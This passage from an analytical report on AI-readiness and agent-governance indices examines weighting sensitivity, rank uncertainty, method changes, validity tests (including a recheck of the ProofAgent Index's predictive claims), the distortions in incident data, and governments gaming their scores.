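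*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) applies a similar method to the Global AI Index, which the media company Tortoise publishes to compare national AI capacity. The paper varies the index's weights and reports the probability that each country holds each rank. Such probabilities are easy to misread. For example, the 48 percent above is the share of the consultants' alternatives that favour A, not the chance that A governs agents better than B.

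### Which choice causes the movement?

Sensitivity analysis divides up the variation between runs. Its basic measure is the first-order index:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Paruolo and colleagues used this statistic to measure a component's influence. Here X is a choice the builders made, such as the kind of mean, and Y is the result the consultants care about, A's lead over B. E[Y | X] is A's lead under each alternative for X, averaged over all the other choices.

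The four leads average +1.3 points, with a variance of 24.5. The two arithmetic runs average +5.5 and the two geometric runs average −2.9. Both averages are 4.2 points from the overall average, so the variance between them is 4.2 squared, or 17.6. The choice of mean therefore explains 17.6 / 24.5, or about 72 percent, of the variance in the leads.

The equal-weight runs average −1.3 and the others average +3.9. The variance of these two averages is 6.9, or about 28 percent of the total variance. If the consultants have time to discuss only one more question, it should be whether good rules can make up for poor redress, because the exact weight of rules matters less to this comparison.

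The two shares add up to almost exactly 100 percent, which means that these choices hardly interact, though such choices often do. Suppose one country leads another by 3 points in three of four runs but trails by 37 when the consultants combine a geometric mean with min-max scaling, which gives the weakest country a zero. The choice of mean and the choice of scaling would each explain a third of the variance, and the last third would come only from their combination. Analysts therefore also report a total-effect index, which adds a choice's interactions to its own effect. In this example, it would be 67 percent for each choice.

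These percentages depend heavily on which alternatives the consultants allowed. If a consumer group persuaded them to add a third set of weights, with 40 percent on redress, A would trail by 6.0 with the arithmetic mean and by 16.2 with the geometric mean. Across all six runs, the weights would explain about 66 percent of the variance and the mean only 34 percent. The advice would then be to spend more time on the weights than on the mean, the reverse of before, even though the countries' data are the same.

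An analysis that tries only mild alternatives will therefore find a stable index. Rost varied the weights of the two heaviest categories in the Sentience Readiness Index by five percentage points. The new rankings had a correlation above 0.99 with the original, and at most two of the 31 jurisdictions changed tier. This is good evidence that small disagreements about those two weights don't matter, but weaker evidence about large ones. If the consultants varied the weight on rules only between 20 and 30 percent and kept the arithmetic mean, A would always beat B.

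### The audit of the Global Index on Responsible AI

The methodology of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* includes a more detailed uncertainty analysis than most AI indices have published. The index's auditors ranked its 135 countries with 47 models, using a tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

| Models | Number | Used for the published intervals? |
|---|---|---|
| Five linear scalings, three sets of weights, arithmetic mean | 15 | Yes |
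| The same scalings and weights, geometric mean | 15 | No |
| Two non-linear scalings, three sets of weights, both means | 12 | No |
| Methods that combine countries' ranks on each indicator | 4 | No |
| Pairwise contests between countries on the three pillars | 1 | No |

Min-max scaling and z-scores are both linear. The three sets of weights were the index's own, equal weights, and random weights within a set range. The auditors included the penalty for government misuse of AI in every ranking.

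With the linear models, a third of the countries have a range of five places or fewer, and 65 percent have a range of ten or fewer. The other 47 countries have wider ranges. The top and bottom of the ranking are steadier than the middle, where about half the countries have ranges wider than ten places.

| Country | Published rank | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Latvia | 9 | 8 to 23 |
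| United States | 27 | 21 to 33 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
| Kazakhstan | 70 | 69 to 71 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135 to 135 |

The index ranks China 35 places ahead of South Africa, but China's rank is close to the best it gets in these models, and South Africa's is close to its worst. The weights are a likely reason. Equal weights raise civil society engagement from 10 to 33 percent of the score, which would help countries with active campaign groups and hurt those without. The auditors found that equal weights moved the ranks more than random weights did, partly because the random weights stayed closer to the index's own.

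The intervals in the table come only from the 15 linear models with an arithmetic mean. They leave out the models with a geometric mean, although the auditors found that the choice of mean changed the ranks more than any other choice. The auditors also dropped each country's best and worst rank, which leaves 13 results per country. Norway's interval of 1 to 1 therefore means that it came first in at least 14 of the 15 models.

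The index's builders explain why they used linear models rather than geometric means. Linear models respect the structure and weights of the index, and their intervals are easier to interpret and consistent with the method the builders chose. Geometric means react strongly to zeros, which are common because governments have only recently begun to make AI policy. Many countries also have uneven profiles, and the builders argue that letting strengths offset weaknesses is vital for describing a field at such an early stage.

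Some of this reasoning is convincing. A method that combines countries' ranks on every indicator and ignores the pillars effectively measures something else, so leaving it out is reasonable. Pairwise contests discard the size of each difference, and the builders had no reason to want that.

The argument against geometric means is weaker. The auditors had already softened the penalty for low scores by adding 50 points to each pillar score. The zeros are also informative. If local researchers searched for a policy on redress and found none, some users will want that gap to count heavily. The analysis is supposed to test the chosen method, so consistency with that method is a poor reason to exclude an alternative.

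The builders could defend the arithmetic mean by saying that offsetting is part of what they mean by responsible AI, so a geometric mean would measure a different concept. That defence would be legitimate if they applied it consistently, but they also claim that their misuse penalty keeps strengths elsewhere from fully offsetting misuse. They should publish two intervals, one for readers who accept the arithmetic mean and a wider one for readers who don't.

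The audit's conclusion also understates how much the results depend on the choice of weights and mean. This choice affects the robustness of results for 47 of the 135 countries, even after excluding the models that moved the ranks most. According to the methodology, it affects "a few countries" and should not count as a weakness.

All 47 models use the same coding of the same 376 policy frameworks and 828 government initiatives, which researchers identified and reviewers checked. Norway might not stay first if a second team searched from scratch. The auditors did test the effect of dropping one indicator at a time. Removing the share of low-carbon electricity moved countries by a combined 34 places, the most of any indicator, compared with 24 for redress. No single indicator seems to decide the ranking.

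The methodology describes the audit as independent, but Daniela Benavente, one of the index's developers, also co-wrote the user guide to the auditing tool. Her expertise probably improved the analysis. Even so, Paruolo and colleagues distinguish developers, who improve an index by testing it themselves, from third parties, who may find features the developers missed. An outside team could start with the excluded models.

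### Ranks that look exact

The problem is much older than AI indices. In a 2009 working paper, *The Tyranny of International Index Rankings* (published in the *Journal of Development Economics* in 2012), Høyland, Moene and Willumsen re-estimated three famous rankings: the UN's Human Development Index, Freedom House's ratings of political freedom and the World Bank's Doing Business.

The model kept each index's indicators but treated them as imperfect signals of a country's underlying performance, much as the Worldwide Governance Indicators do. It also allowed errors to be correlated across related indicators, such as literacy and school enrolment. It produced a range of plausible ranks for every country.

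The 2007 Human Development Index put Iceland first, followed by Norway, Canada and Australia. Høyland and colleagues found that 31 countries had at least a 5 percent chance of belonging in the top ten and that none had more than a 75 percent chance. The probability that all four leaders belonged there was below a third, and the probability that their exact order was right was practically zero. The index separated the least developed countries much more clearly.

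The re-estimated ranking of the Human Development Index correlated with the original at 0.995. A correlation that high mostly reflects the large differences between countries like Norway and Niger, which no sensible method would reverse. It is weak evidence about whether Norway belongs ahead of Canada, though builders often cite such correlations as proof of robustness.

Doing Business fared worse. Høyland and colleagues could hardly find any differences among more than 100 countries in the middle of its ranking. The World Bank had praised three governments for climbing, and the 95 percent intervals for their ranks were wide:

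| Country | Published rank | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 18 | 14 to 60 |
| Saudi Arabia | 23 | 18 to 74 |
| Mauritius | 27 | 21 to 86 |

Høyland and colleagues go too far in concluding that these countries' gains can't be significant, because an interval for one year does not test a change between years. If a survey question always makes Georgia look slightly too good, the error is in both years' scores, and subtracting one from the other removes it. The wide intervals are strong evidence against taking "18th" literally, but testing the gains would require modelling both years together.

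The method also suits agent readiness poorly. Høyland and colleagues assume that all the indicators reflect one underlying quality, so if a country had excellent records but no redress, their model would treat the difference as measurement error and widen every country's interval.

According to *Dubious rankings with great political significance*, from the researchers' own University of Oslo, the research led the World Bank to present its rankings with slightly less certainty.

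### Climbing a ladder that somebody replaced

Ranks mislead even more when readers compare them across years and the method has changed, as it has in the Government AI Readiness Index. *Data Critique*, a page on a UCLA website, describes the 2024 edition as having 40 indicators in three pillars and leaving out countries with too little data. The 2025 edition is built to answer a different question, has 69 indicators in six pillars, and covers 195 countries. Iida and colleagues nevertheless report that Spain rose from 31st to 13th and Jamaica from 122nd to 99th.

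Governments celebrated such rises. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation announced in *+14 spots in a year* (2025) that the country had climbed 14 positions in a year. Kazakhstan's AI ministry highlighted a 16-place rise, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia's Leader in AI Readiness*. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* attributed this rise to stronger policies, better digital infrastructure and wider use of AI in public administration. A Cambodian ministry called its country's move from 145th to 118th "remarkable progress", according to AKP's *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (2026).

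All of these countries may have improved, but as with China's rise, the ranks can't separate progress from the change of method.

Oxford Insights published the same edition of the index in December 2025 and replaced it in January 2026 because the first version contained incorrect scores and rankings. Some of the December ranks still appear in news reports and government announcements, including *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025).

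| Country | 2024 edition | 2025 edition, December version | 2025 edition, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23 | 6 | 8 |
| Ukraine | 54 | 40 | 41 |
| Philippines | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| Kazakhstan | 76 | 60 | 58 |

The correction moved the Philippines six places, almost as far as the seven-place climb reported in the news. South Korea went from 8th to 5th and Taiwan from 26th to 31st. The text of the corrected report still lists the Philippines' rise as seven places, although its new rank implies thirteen.

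Correcting mistakes publicly is good practice, and Oxford Insights had done it before, replacing the first version of its 2023 edition after two weeks to make minor corrections (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023). Sharing the data with the governments concerned a month before publishing the ranking would probably catch more errors before anyone issues a press release.

Builders can separate real change from a change of method if they apply the new method to last year's evidence. The difference between two published scores then splits into two parts:

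change in score = (new method, new evidence − new method, old evidence) + (new method, old evidence − old method, old evidence)

When an index changes its method, the change in a country's published score combines the country's own change with the effect of the new method. Suppose country A scored 85 for rules, 15 for redress, and 80 and 70 on the other two measures last year. This year its rules and redress scores each rose by five points, and the other two stayed the same. If the index switches from an arithmetic mean to a geometric mean, A's published score falls from 62.5 to 56.3, an apparent loss of about six points. Last year's scores give 51.7 under the new method, so A gained about five points and the change of method took away about eleven.

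This requires the old evidence to cover the new indicators, and an index that has added 29 indicators may have no old data for many of them.

The Global Index on Responsible AI faced the same problem in 2026 and handled it better. It had moved from three dimensions to five, merged two pillars and changed how it treats enabling conditions, so it did not compare total scores with those of the first edition. It matched 14 of the new indicators to old ones and compared only simple facts, such as whether a country has a policy framework, whether the framework is binding, and whether there is at least one initiative. Where a definition had changed substantially, it reclassified the old evidence.

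Reporting that a country has moved from a guideline on redress to a binding law is less exciting than announcing that it has climbed 16 places in the ranking, but it describes a real change in the country's law.

### What to publish

The consultants should drop the decimals first. The Government AI Readiness Index reports scores to two decimal places, such as 88.36 for the United States and 74.66 for Canada. Suppose the consultants' index averages 24 equally weighted indicators, each rated 0, 1 or 2, and reports the result on a 100-point scale. If one coder changes one rating by one step, that indicator moves by 50 points and the total by about two. If one in six ratings were a step too high or too low at random, the total would typically be off by about four points. In that case, even whole numbers would imply too much precision, and rounding to the nearest five would be fairer.

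The consultants should also publish two labeled intervals with every score. One should show how much the score would change if the builders had chosen different weights and means, and the other should show the uncertainty in the evidence, estimated from double coding and unscorable items. A reader who disagrees with the weights needs the first, and a government that thinks the coders overlooked its complaints office needs the second. Merging them would hide which source of uncertainty is larger.

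Bands suit a public summary better than ranks. Rost groups jurisdictions into tiers and asks readers to treat the order within each tier as indicative. But a border between bands, like a gate, turns a small difference into a large one. A country that lands in the second band in 60 percent of runs and the third in 40 percent should appear as "second or third". The consultants should also draw the borders at natural gaps in the scores or at standards they can put into words, before they know which governments fall on either side.

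Overlapping intervals can also mislead, so anyone who needs to compare two particular countries should get a direct comparison. Suppose a fourth country, D, scores exactly three points below A on every function. Across the four runs in the first table, A's total ranges from 56 to 70 and D's from 53 to 67. The intervals overlap from 56 to 67, but A is ahead in every run because any choice that raises or lowers one total changes the other by nearly the same amount.

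When one country is better on every component, no choice of weights or mean can reverse the order. The Global Index's auditors call this absolute dominance. The consultants could publish a grid showing how often each country beats each of the others, and claim that one is ahead only if it wins at least 95 percent of the runs. They would mark all other pairs, including A and B, "no clear difference".

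Under these rules, the ministry's 61, the average of 95, 80, 49 and 20, becomes a range from 43 to 68. The total depends on which kind of mean is used and on whether the weights are equal or put 40 percent on rules or on redress. The 48 that a second team might have reached falls within that range. The neighbour, with 61 on everything, stays at 61 throughout, so neither country clearly ranks higher. The consultants can still tell the ministry that its country is well ahead of the neighbour on rules and on seeing what agents do, and well behind on stopping them and compensating the people they harm.

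## How can an index be shown to measure what it says it measures?

The ministry's total ranges from 43 to 68 depending on the weights and formulas, but we can't tell from that range whether any of those totals describes the country's ability to govern agents. A robust index, whose results change little when its builders change their method, can still be invalid.

Some mistakes make an index more stable. Suppose the consultants had ignored the ministry's definition and averaged broadband, schooling and research output, which all tend to be higher in rich countries. If the three correlate at 0.9, changing equal weights to 60, 20 and 20 percent produces scores that correlate at 0.99 with the originals. If the consultants had instead averaged three uncorrelated parts of agent governance, the correlation after the same change would have been 0.87. The first index would do better in a robustness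 test, although it doesn't measure whether anyone can stop a faulty agent.

### Four ways to fail

Early test designers called a test valid if its scores correlated with what it was supposed to predict. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, describes how this changed. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity for attributes that have no single outcome to check against, and in 1989 Samuel Messick brought the various kinds of validity evidence together under that concept. On Messick's view, a score can be valid for one use and not for another. The ministry's 61 could be good evidence that the country has passed rules on agents but poor evidence that it can help people whom agents harm.

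Messick described two main threats to validity. A measure can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, as a governance readiness index would if it didn't cover redress, or its scores can depend on something else, such as national income. Four kinds of evidence can reveal these problems.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | A result that would fail an index of agent governance |
|---|---|---|
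| Content | The indicators cover the whole definition and nothing outside it | Specialists who read the definition find no indicator for redress |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other measures of the same thing | A second team rates the same powers from different evidence, and its scores are unrelated |
| Discriminant | Scores differ from measures of other things | Scores follow income more closely than they follow other measures of agent governance |
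| Predictive | Scores forecast something that happens later | Authorities with high scores answer test reports no better than those with low scores |

Content validity is the easiest to test. The consultants could give ten specialists, including a consumer lawyer and a security engineer, the definition of readiness and a shuffled list of indicators without headings. Each specialist would assign every indicator to one of the eight functions or to none. If most of them assign "has a national AI strategy" to none, the consultants should drop it. If no indicator is assigned to redress, the index leaves out part of readiness. The World Internet Conference's agent indicator, which includes no facts about remedies, would fail this test against the ministry's definition, though it may cover everything its builders intended.

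### Seven indices that disagree

The best-known comparison of AI readiness indices is Levy Yeyati's *Are we ready for AI?* (2025). Albayaydh and Flechais cite the peer-reviewed version, which the Inter-American Development Bank published in 2026, for an average correlation of 33 to 47 percent across seven indices.

That figure combines two averages. Levy Yeyati first compared five indices: Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, Tortoise's Global AI Index, Stanford's ranking of national AI activity and the OECD's Going Digital data, which cover digital technology in general. Their scores correlated at 0.47 on average. Adding the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI lowered the average to 0.33. Individual pairs vary far more. The Oxford Insights and IMF indices correlate at 0.93, Tortoise and the OECD at 0.05, and the Global Index on Responsible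 AI and Stanford at −0.44.

These numbers show that the seven indices are not interchangeable measures of "AI readiness". China, for example, came first of 40 countries in the AGILE Index and 32nd in the Global Index. But the numbers don't show that any one index is invalid. Stanford counts research and AI models while the Global Index looks at rights, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. Coverage also affects the correlations. If two indices correlate at 0.9 across all countries, they would correlate at only about 0.72 in a group of countries whose scores are half as spread out, and Stanford covers just 36 countries.

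A fairer test of convergence compares the governance parts alone. Levy Yeyati's appendix reports those correlations.

| | Oxford Insights: governance and ethics | IMF: regulation and ethics | Global Index: AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF: regulation and ethics | 0.85 | | |
| Global Index: AI governance | 0.79 | 0.78 | |
| AGILE: governance environment | 0.02 | −0.15 | −0.32 |
| AGILE: governance instruments | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
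| AGILE: governance effectiveness | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The first three appear to agree well, but neither of the two perception-based indicators in the IMF's part concerns AI. If Oxford Insights' score for AI governance correlates at 0.85 with a measure that has no AI in it, both probably reflect how well the country is run. Such a correlation casts doubt on discriminant validity, even though it looks like evidence of convergent validity. The dispute over the six Worldwide Governance Indicators raised the same problem.

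AGILE's governance pillars barely agree with the others or with one another, partly because its governance environment pillar includes a country's exposure to AI risk.

Levy Yeyati also argues that index builders count published strategies and patents because they are easy to count, and miss AI that people use in informal businesses or that governments document only in Spanish or Portuguese. He thinks Uruguay, which has excellent digital public services, scores modestly because the indices give too much weight to research and patents.

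This is a persuasive criticism of what the indices count, but a less convincing explanation of Latin America's low scores. Levy Yeyati's own regressions, which control for income, put the region 9 points below other countries on the Oxford Insights index and almost 13 below on the Global Index, which is about rights and public policy. If patents were the main cause, the gap should be smaller on the Global Index, though points on different indices aren't strictly comparable. Only evidence from outside the indices, such as how Uruguay's authorities handle a complaint, could show whether the region is less ready or the indices measure it badly.

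### What a link with income shows

In Levy Yeyati's regressions, income per person has a significant positive relationship with six of the seven indices, all except Stanford's. A country with twice the income of another scores about 5.6 points higher on the Global Index. Levy Yeyati nevertheless describes the correlation between income and the indices as mostly weak, and concludes that a country need not be rich to be ready for AI. The correlations behind this description, which range from 0.01 to 0.70, are between GDP and sub-scores for innovation, so they don't measure how income relates to the indices as a whole.

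Rich countries can afford engineers and courts, so even a perfect measure of agent governance would probably correlate with income. A strong correlation therefore wouldn't prove that an index measures wealth instead of governance, and a correlation of zero wouldn't prove that it is valid, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated with income.

The useful question is whether the index reveals anything that income does not. To find out, the consultants need an outcome, such as the share of test complaints that each country's authority answers properly. They can then calculate the partial correlation, which is the relationship between the index and the outcome once income is held constant:

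partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between index and outcome, r₂ between index and income, and r₃ between outcome and income. Suppose r₂ is 0.8 and r₃ is 0.6. If r₁ is 0.5, the partial correlation is only 0.04, so the index adds almost nothing to what the ministry could learn from GDP. If r₁ is 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.46, and the index adds a good deal.

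The consultants should also look at countries whose scores are far from what their income would predict. If a poor country scores high for redress, the score is either accurate or a coding error, and filing a few test complaints there would help to tell which.

### The ProofAgent Index's test

Bousetouane's ProofAgent Index has come closer than any other instrument in this field to a published predictive test. It scores an agent from 0 to 100 in each of four areas: its behaviour under adversarial testing (evaluation), the quality of its instructions and data (context), its compliance evidence, and the organisation's governance of it. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four, with equal weights. A blocking fault caps that score at 64, one point below the minimum for release with caveats.

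The test covered 12 configurations, which combined three language models of increasing capability, two domains (healthcare and finance), and two setups (weak and strong). For each configuration, the software calculated the index from 25 turns of conversation containing traps, then ran 10 turns with different traps as an exam. Eight configurations failed the exam and four passed.

Bousetouane reports an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.98. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen configuration that passed scores higher than a randomly chosen one that failed, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The eight failures and four passes make 32 pairs. The passing configuration scores higher in 31 of them and ties in one, so the AUC is 31.5 / 32, or 0.98.

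The paper compares this with simpler predictors and argues that the full index does better. But it also lists every configuration's scores, and repeating the comparison with those scores gives different results.

| Predictor | AUC in the paper | AUC from the listed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation alone | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Context alone | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Geometric mean of evaluation and context | 0.94 | 1.00 |
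| Arithmetic mean of all four | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Full index without the cap | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Full index with the cap | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Every configuration that failed scored 52.04 or less on evaluation, and every one that passed scored at least 96, so evaluation alone separates them perfectly. Adding the other three dimensions makes the prediction slightly worse. Bousetouane may have calculated the published comparison from other data, but the listed scores contradict the claim based on that comparison.

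The one tie comes from rounding. Both configurations appear as 80.00, but the listed dimension scores give 80.002 for the one that failed and 79.997 for the one that passed. Without rounding, the index ranks that pair in the wrong order and its AUC is 0.97.

The cap of 64 changed no scores, because the six configurations it applied to all scored 56.78 or lower before the cap. The gate also had no effect in the two cases where it could have helped, both of which paired the weakest model with a strong setup. These two configurations had no blocking fault on record, received the verdict "ready with caveats", and then failed the exam.

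The test provides even less evidence about governance. The weak setups had poor instructions and no complete governance profile, while the strong ones had better instructions and fuller governance evidence, so instructions and governance always changed together. Governance scores ran from 50 to 64 in the weak setups and from 78 to 93 in the strong ones. If the strong setups do better, this design cannot show how much of the difference is due to governance. Adding two setups, one with good instructions and poor governance and one with poor instructions and good governance, would separate the effects of the two factors.

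Even then, the exam would be the wrong outcome to test against. Whether an organisation has someone on call to roll back an agent has no effect on whether the agent falls for a trap in a ten-turn conversation. The configuration with the highest governance score, 93, failed the exam, but this is not evidence against governance, which matters after an agent has gone wrong. A fair test would be to plant a fault in a running agent and time how long staff take to notice it, stop the agent and undo its actions.

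The same software also set the traps and judged both rounds. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes predictive validity for agents as the ability to predict performance in real deployment, but the exam is closer to a repeat of the same test. In Bousetouane's larger set of 10,000 turns, the strong setup cut the middle model's error rate from 49.8 to 0.5 percent. That is good evidence that better setups prevent errors on these traps, but it doesn't test the index.

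Bousetouane's company develops the tool and benefits from a good result, but publishing the scores was good practice because it let readers find these problems. Few country indices could be checked against any outcome this way.

### When better government produces worse numbers

Country indices are harder to test because the recorded outcomes depend on who counts them. The clearest precedent is the Global Health Security Index, which rated countries' readiness for epidemics and appeared in October 2019, just before COVID-19.

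*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared the index with a World Health Organization assessment of the same capacities. The two correlated at 0.82, which is strong convergent evidence. But neither predicted COVID-19 deaths per million by July 2020, while the share of people aged 65 and over did. The simple correlations with deaths were positive, at 0.31 and 0.37, so countries that looked better prepared tended to record more deaths, and the United States had the highest index score.

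The result also depended on the date, so a critic and a defender of the index could each have picked one that supported their case. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the index with death rates in major EU countries and the UK. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic and had disappeared by the end of 2020. By July 2021 it was −0.55, a negative correlation, as the index's builders would have hoped.

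Much of the early pattern may have come from differences in how completely countries counted infections. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated that high-income countries recorded about 28 percent of their infections, and sub-Saharan Africa less than half of one percent. Countries with higher scores recorded a larger share. Over the first 100 days, the index had no clear relationship with reported cases, but each 10 percent increase in a country's score was associated with 13.5 percent fewer estimated total infections.

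This doesn't fully vindicate the index. The estimated totals come from a model. One check compared excess deaths with reported COVID-19 deaths and found a relationship with the index when it used that model's estimates, but not when it used those of the WHO or *The Economist*. One of the researchers also works for an organisation that helped to create the index. But whichever estimates are right, a good surveillance system makes a country's recorded outcomes look worse.

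The same will happen with agents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that incident counts mix three things, which can be written as:

recorded incidents = use of agents × harms per use × share of harms that get recorded

Suppose a country opens a complaints office that halves the number of harmful incidents involving AI agents and raises the share that are recorded from 5 to 20 percent. Recorded incidents would double, and an index builder who treated low counts as success would conclude that the office had failed.

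The same problem affects totals over time. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to figures cited by Schwab and colleagues. If the share of harms recorded stayed the same, harms per use fell by 22 percent if AI use doubled between those years, but rose by 17 percent if use grew by a third. Nobody knows the growth in use precisely enough to tell whether harms per use rose or fell.

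Several other features of the data would distort a comparison between countries:

- **Press coverage.** News-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges about its own data. A country whose newspapers don't cover AI will look safe.
- **Definitions.** *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database includes events that very nearly caused harm, while another repository also takes in events that could cause harm.
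- **Units.** Mengesha and colleagues searched for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harms went from 2 to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries bundled many cases together.
- **Detection.** Companies publish how many accounts they ban, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) treats these figures as partly a measure of spending on detection. A careless company would report very few.

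*Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026) proposes checking its governance scores against audit findings, disclosed incidents and regulators' fines. Fines are ambiguous in the same way as suspension orders, so the builders would have to say in advance whether they expect high scorers to impose more or fewer of them.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions, and it has records of the miles the cars drive. Better data on AI agents would need a similar measure of use, but no public equivalent of miles driven exists for them. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared California's collision reports with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, spread over more than ten years. The incidents took 170 days on average to appear in reports, and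 more than half the months had none. The researchers judged statistical models inadequate on their own, even with corrections for delay, exposure and media attention, and recommended panels of experts who use the data as one input.

An incident can also involve several countries. If an American company's agent, running on a server in Ireland, empties a Kenyan shop's account, all three countries could record the incident, or none could. A test of redress should count it towards Kenya, where the shop owner needs help, but the United States may matter more for a test of supervision. Mengesha and colleagues found that the EU's reports of serious incidents go to different authorities with no duty to combine or publish them, so those reports won't settle such cases soon.

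Few countries have records of agent incidents that go back more than a year or two, and there aren't many countries to compare. In a sample of 24, like the World Internet Conference's, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and an index with a real but modest ability to predict harm would usually fall short of that.

### Tests the consultants could run now

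The consultants can avoid most of these problems by creating or choosing outcome measures that don't depend on how well a country counts its own failures.

**Known-groups comparison.** The consultants would look for countries that almost certainly differ in agent governance and check whether the index separates them. Faulty products sold in many countries provide good cases. Suppose one authority ordered a correction, while an authority in a country with similar income received the same complaints and did nothing. The first country should score higher on interruption. If the consultants choose five such pairs before looking at the scores, an index that ranked each pair at random would get all five right once in 32 tries. They must leave these cases out of the scores, or they would be testing the index on evidence it already includes. Failing the test can expose a bad index, but passing isn't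 enough to validate one, because telling an active authority from a passive one is easier than ranking two active ones.

In blind recoding, a second team would score the same evidence without knowing which country it came from. If rich countries lose eight points on average when their names are removed and poor ones gain three, the first team was scoring reputation. Coders will recognise some countries by their famous laws, so the consultants could also write a short account of how an authority handled a complaint, randomly assign half the coders to see it labelled "Denmark" and half "Ghana", and compare the ratings. A difference larger than chance would be bias. Neither test would reveal evidence that the first team failed to collect.

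**Incident reporting drills.** The test reports that count as the highest level of evidence can also be used as an outcome, provided that the consultants keep the results out of the index while they test it. They might choose twelve countries at random, four from each of three income groups, and report the same ten minor but real faults to each country's authority through different senders. At least one fault should involve a foreign developer, because the World Internet Conference identified cross-border information exchange and exercises as a particularly clear gap. It also found that fewer than 30 percent of its 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so many drills will get no answer, which is a usable result, unlike an empty incident database. With twelve countries, only a correlation of about 0.58 or more between index scores and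 drill results would be distinguishable from chance, so the first drills could confirm a strong relationship but not a weak one.

**Registered predictions.** Before collecting evidence for the next edition, the consultants should publish their predictions, including the outcome, the date and the comparison. For example, they could predict that the six authorities with the highest scores for incident reporting will send useful answers to at least twice as many test reports as the other six. They should also publish a rival prediction based on income alone. If income predicts the results equally well, the index has added nothing to the prediction. Fixing the date in advance would prevent them from choosing the year that favors the index. In Goldschmidt's results, the same index looks harmful in one year and helpful in the next.

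The predictions have to be able to fail. Almost any index could safely predict that Norway will do better than South Sudan, so most predictions should compare countries within the same income group. If the high scorers ignore their test reports, the consultants should publish that result too, along with the indicators they will change, before sending the next set of reports.

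## What happens when governments and companies work to raise their scores?

If the consultants' index starts to predict anything, ministers will pay attention to it, and some will change what they do to score better. People publish indices partly to prompt such changes, but an index that was valid in its first year can stop being valid because of them.

Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in the 1970s, holds that the more decision-makers rely on a number, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was American police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed. The police improved their figures by recording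 those burglaries as solved, even when the real culprit was still free.

The British economist Charles Goodhart's law is about prediction. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. The better-known version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

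A measure can mislead even if nobody cheats. Manheim (2020) points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that tall people tend to be better at basketball, but that the best few players among very tall people are unlikely to be the tallest few. Similarly, authorities with more staff probably handle agent incidents better in general, but a ministry that copied the authority with the most staff would probably not be copying the best one. Once governments learn that staff numbers count toward their scores, some will also reassign people on paper.

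### Four ways to raise a score

| Response | Example in agent governance | Effect on readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Real reform | A consumer authority hires engineers who can read an agent's logs, and shop owners start to get refunds | Rises |
| Reform confined to what the index measures | An authority answers every incident report within three days, because the index times first answers, and takes the staff from investigations | May rise or fall |
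| Relabelling | A ministry posts an old list of software suppliers as its "register of agents", and nobody maintains it | Unchanged |
| Pressure on the publisher | A minister asks the index's director for a change of method while the two are negotiating a consulting contract | Unchanged |

The score rises in all four cases. Relabelling resembles isomorphic mimicry, except that the audience is an index instead of a donor.

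Reforms limited to what the index measures are the hardest to judge, because they may be honest and can help people, as quicker answers do. Manheim gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and starts giving marks for questions. The students then ask more questions, many of which waste the class's time. Similarly, an authority that knows the consultants are timing its first answer has an incentive to send a fast but useless one.

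### How Doing Business changed governments

The World Bank's Doing Business report is the best-documented case of governments trying to climb a ranking. It scored how quickly and cheaply a standard firm could complete procedures such as registering a business. The Bank first published the data in 2002 and ranked every covered country from 2006. A 2005 staff paper explained the appeal of a single rank: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win."

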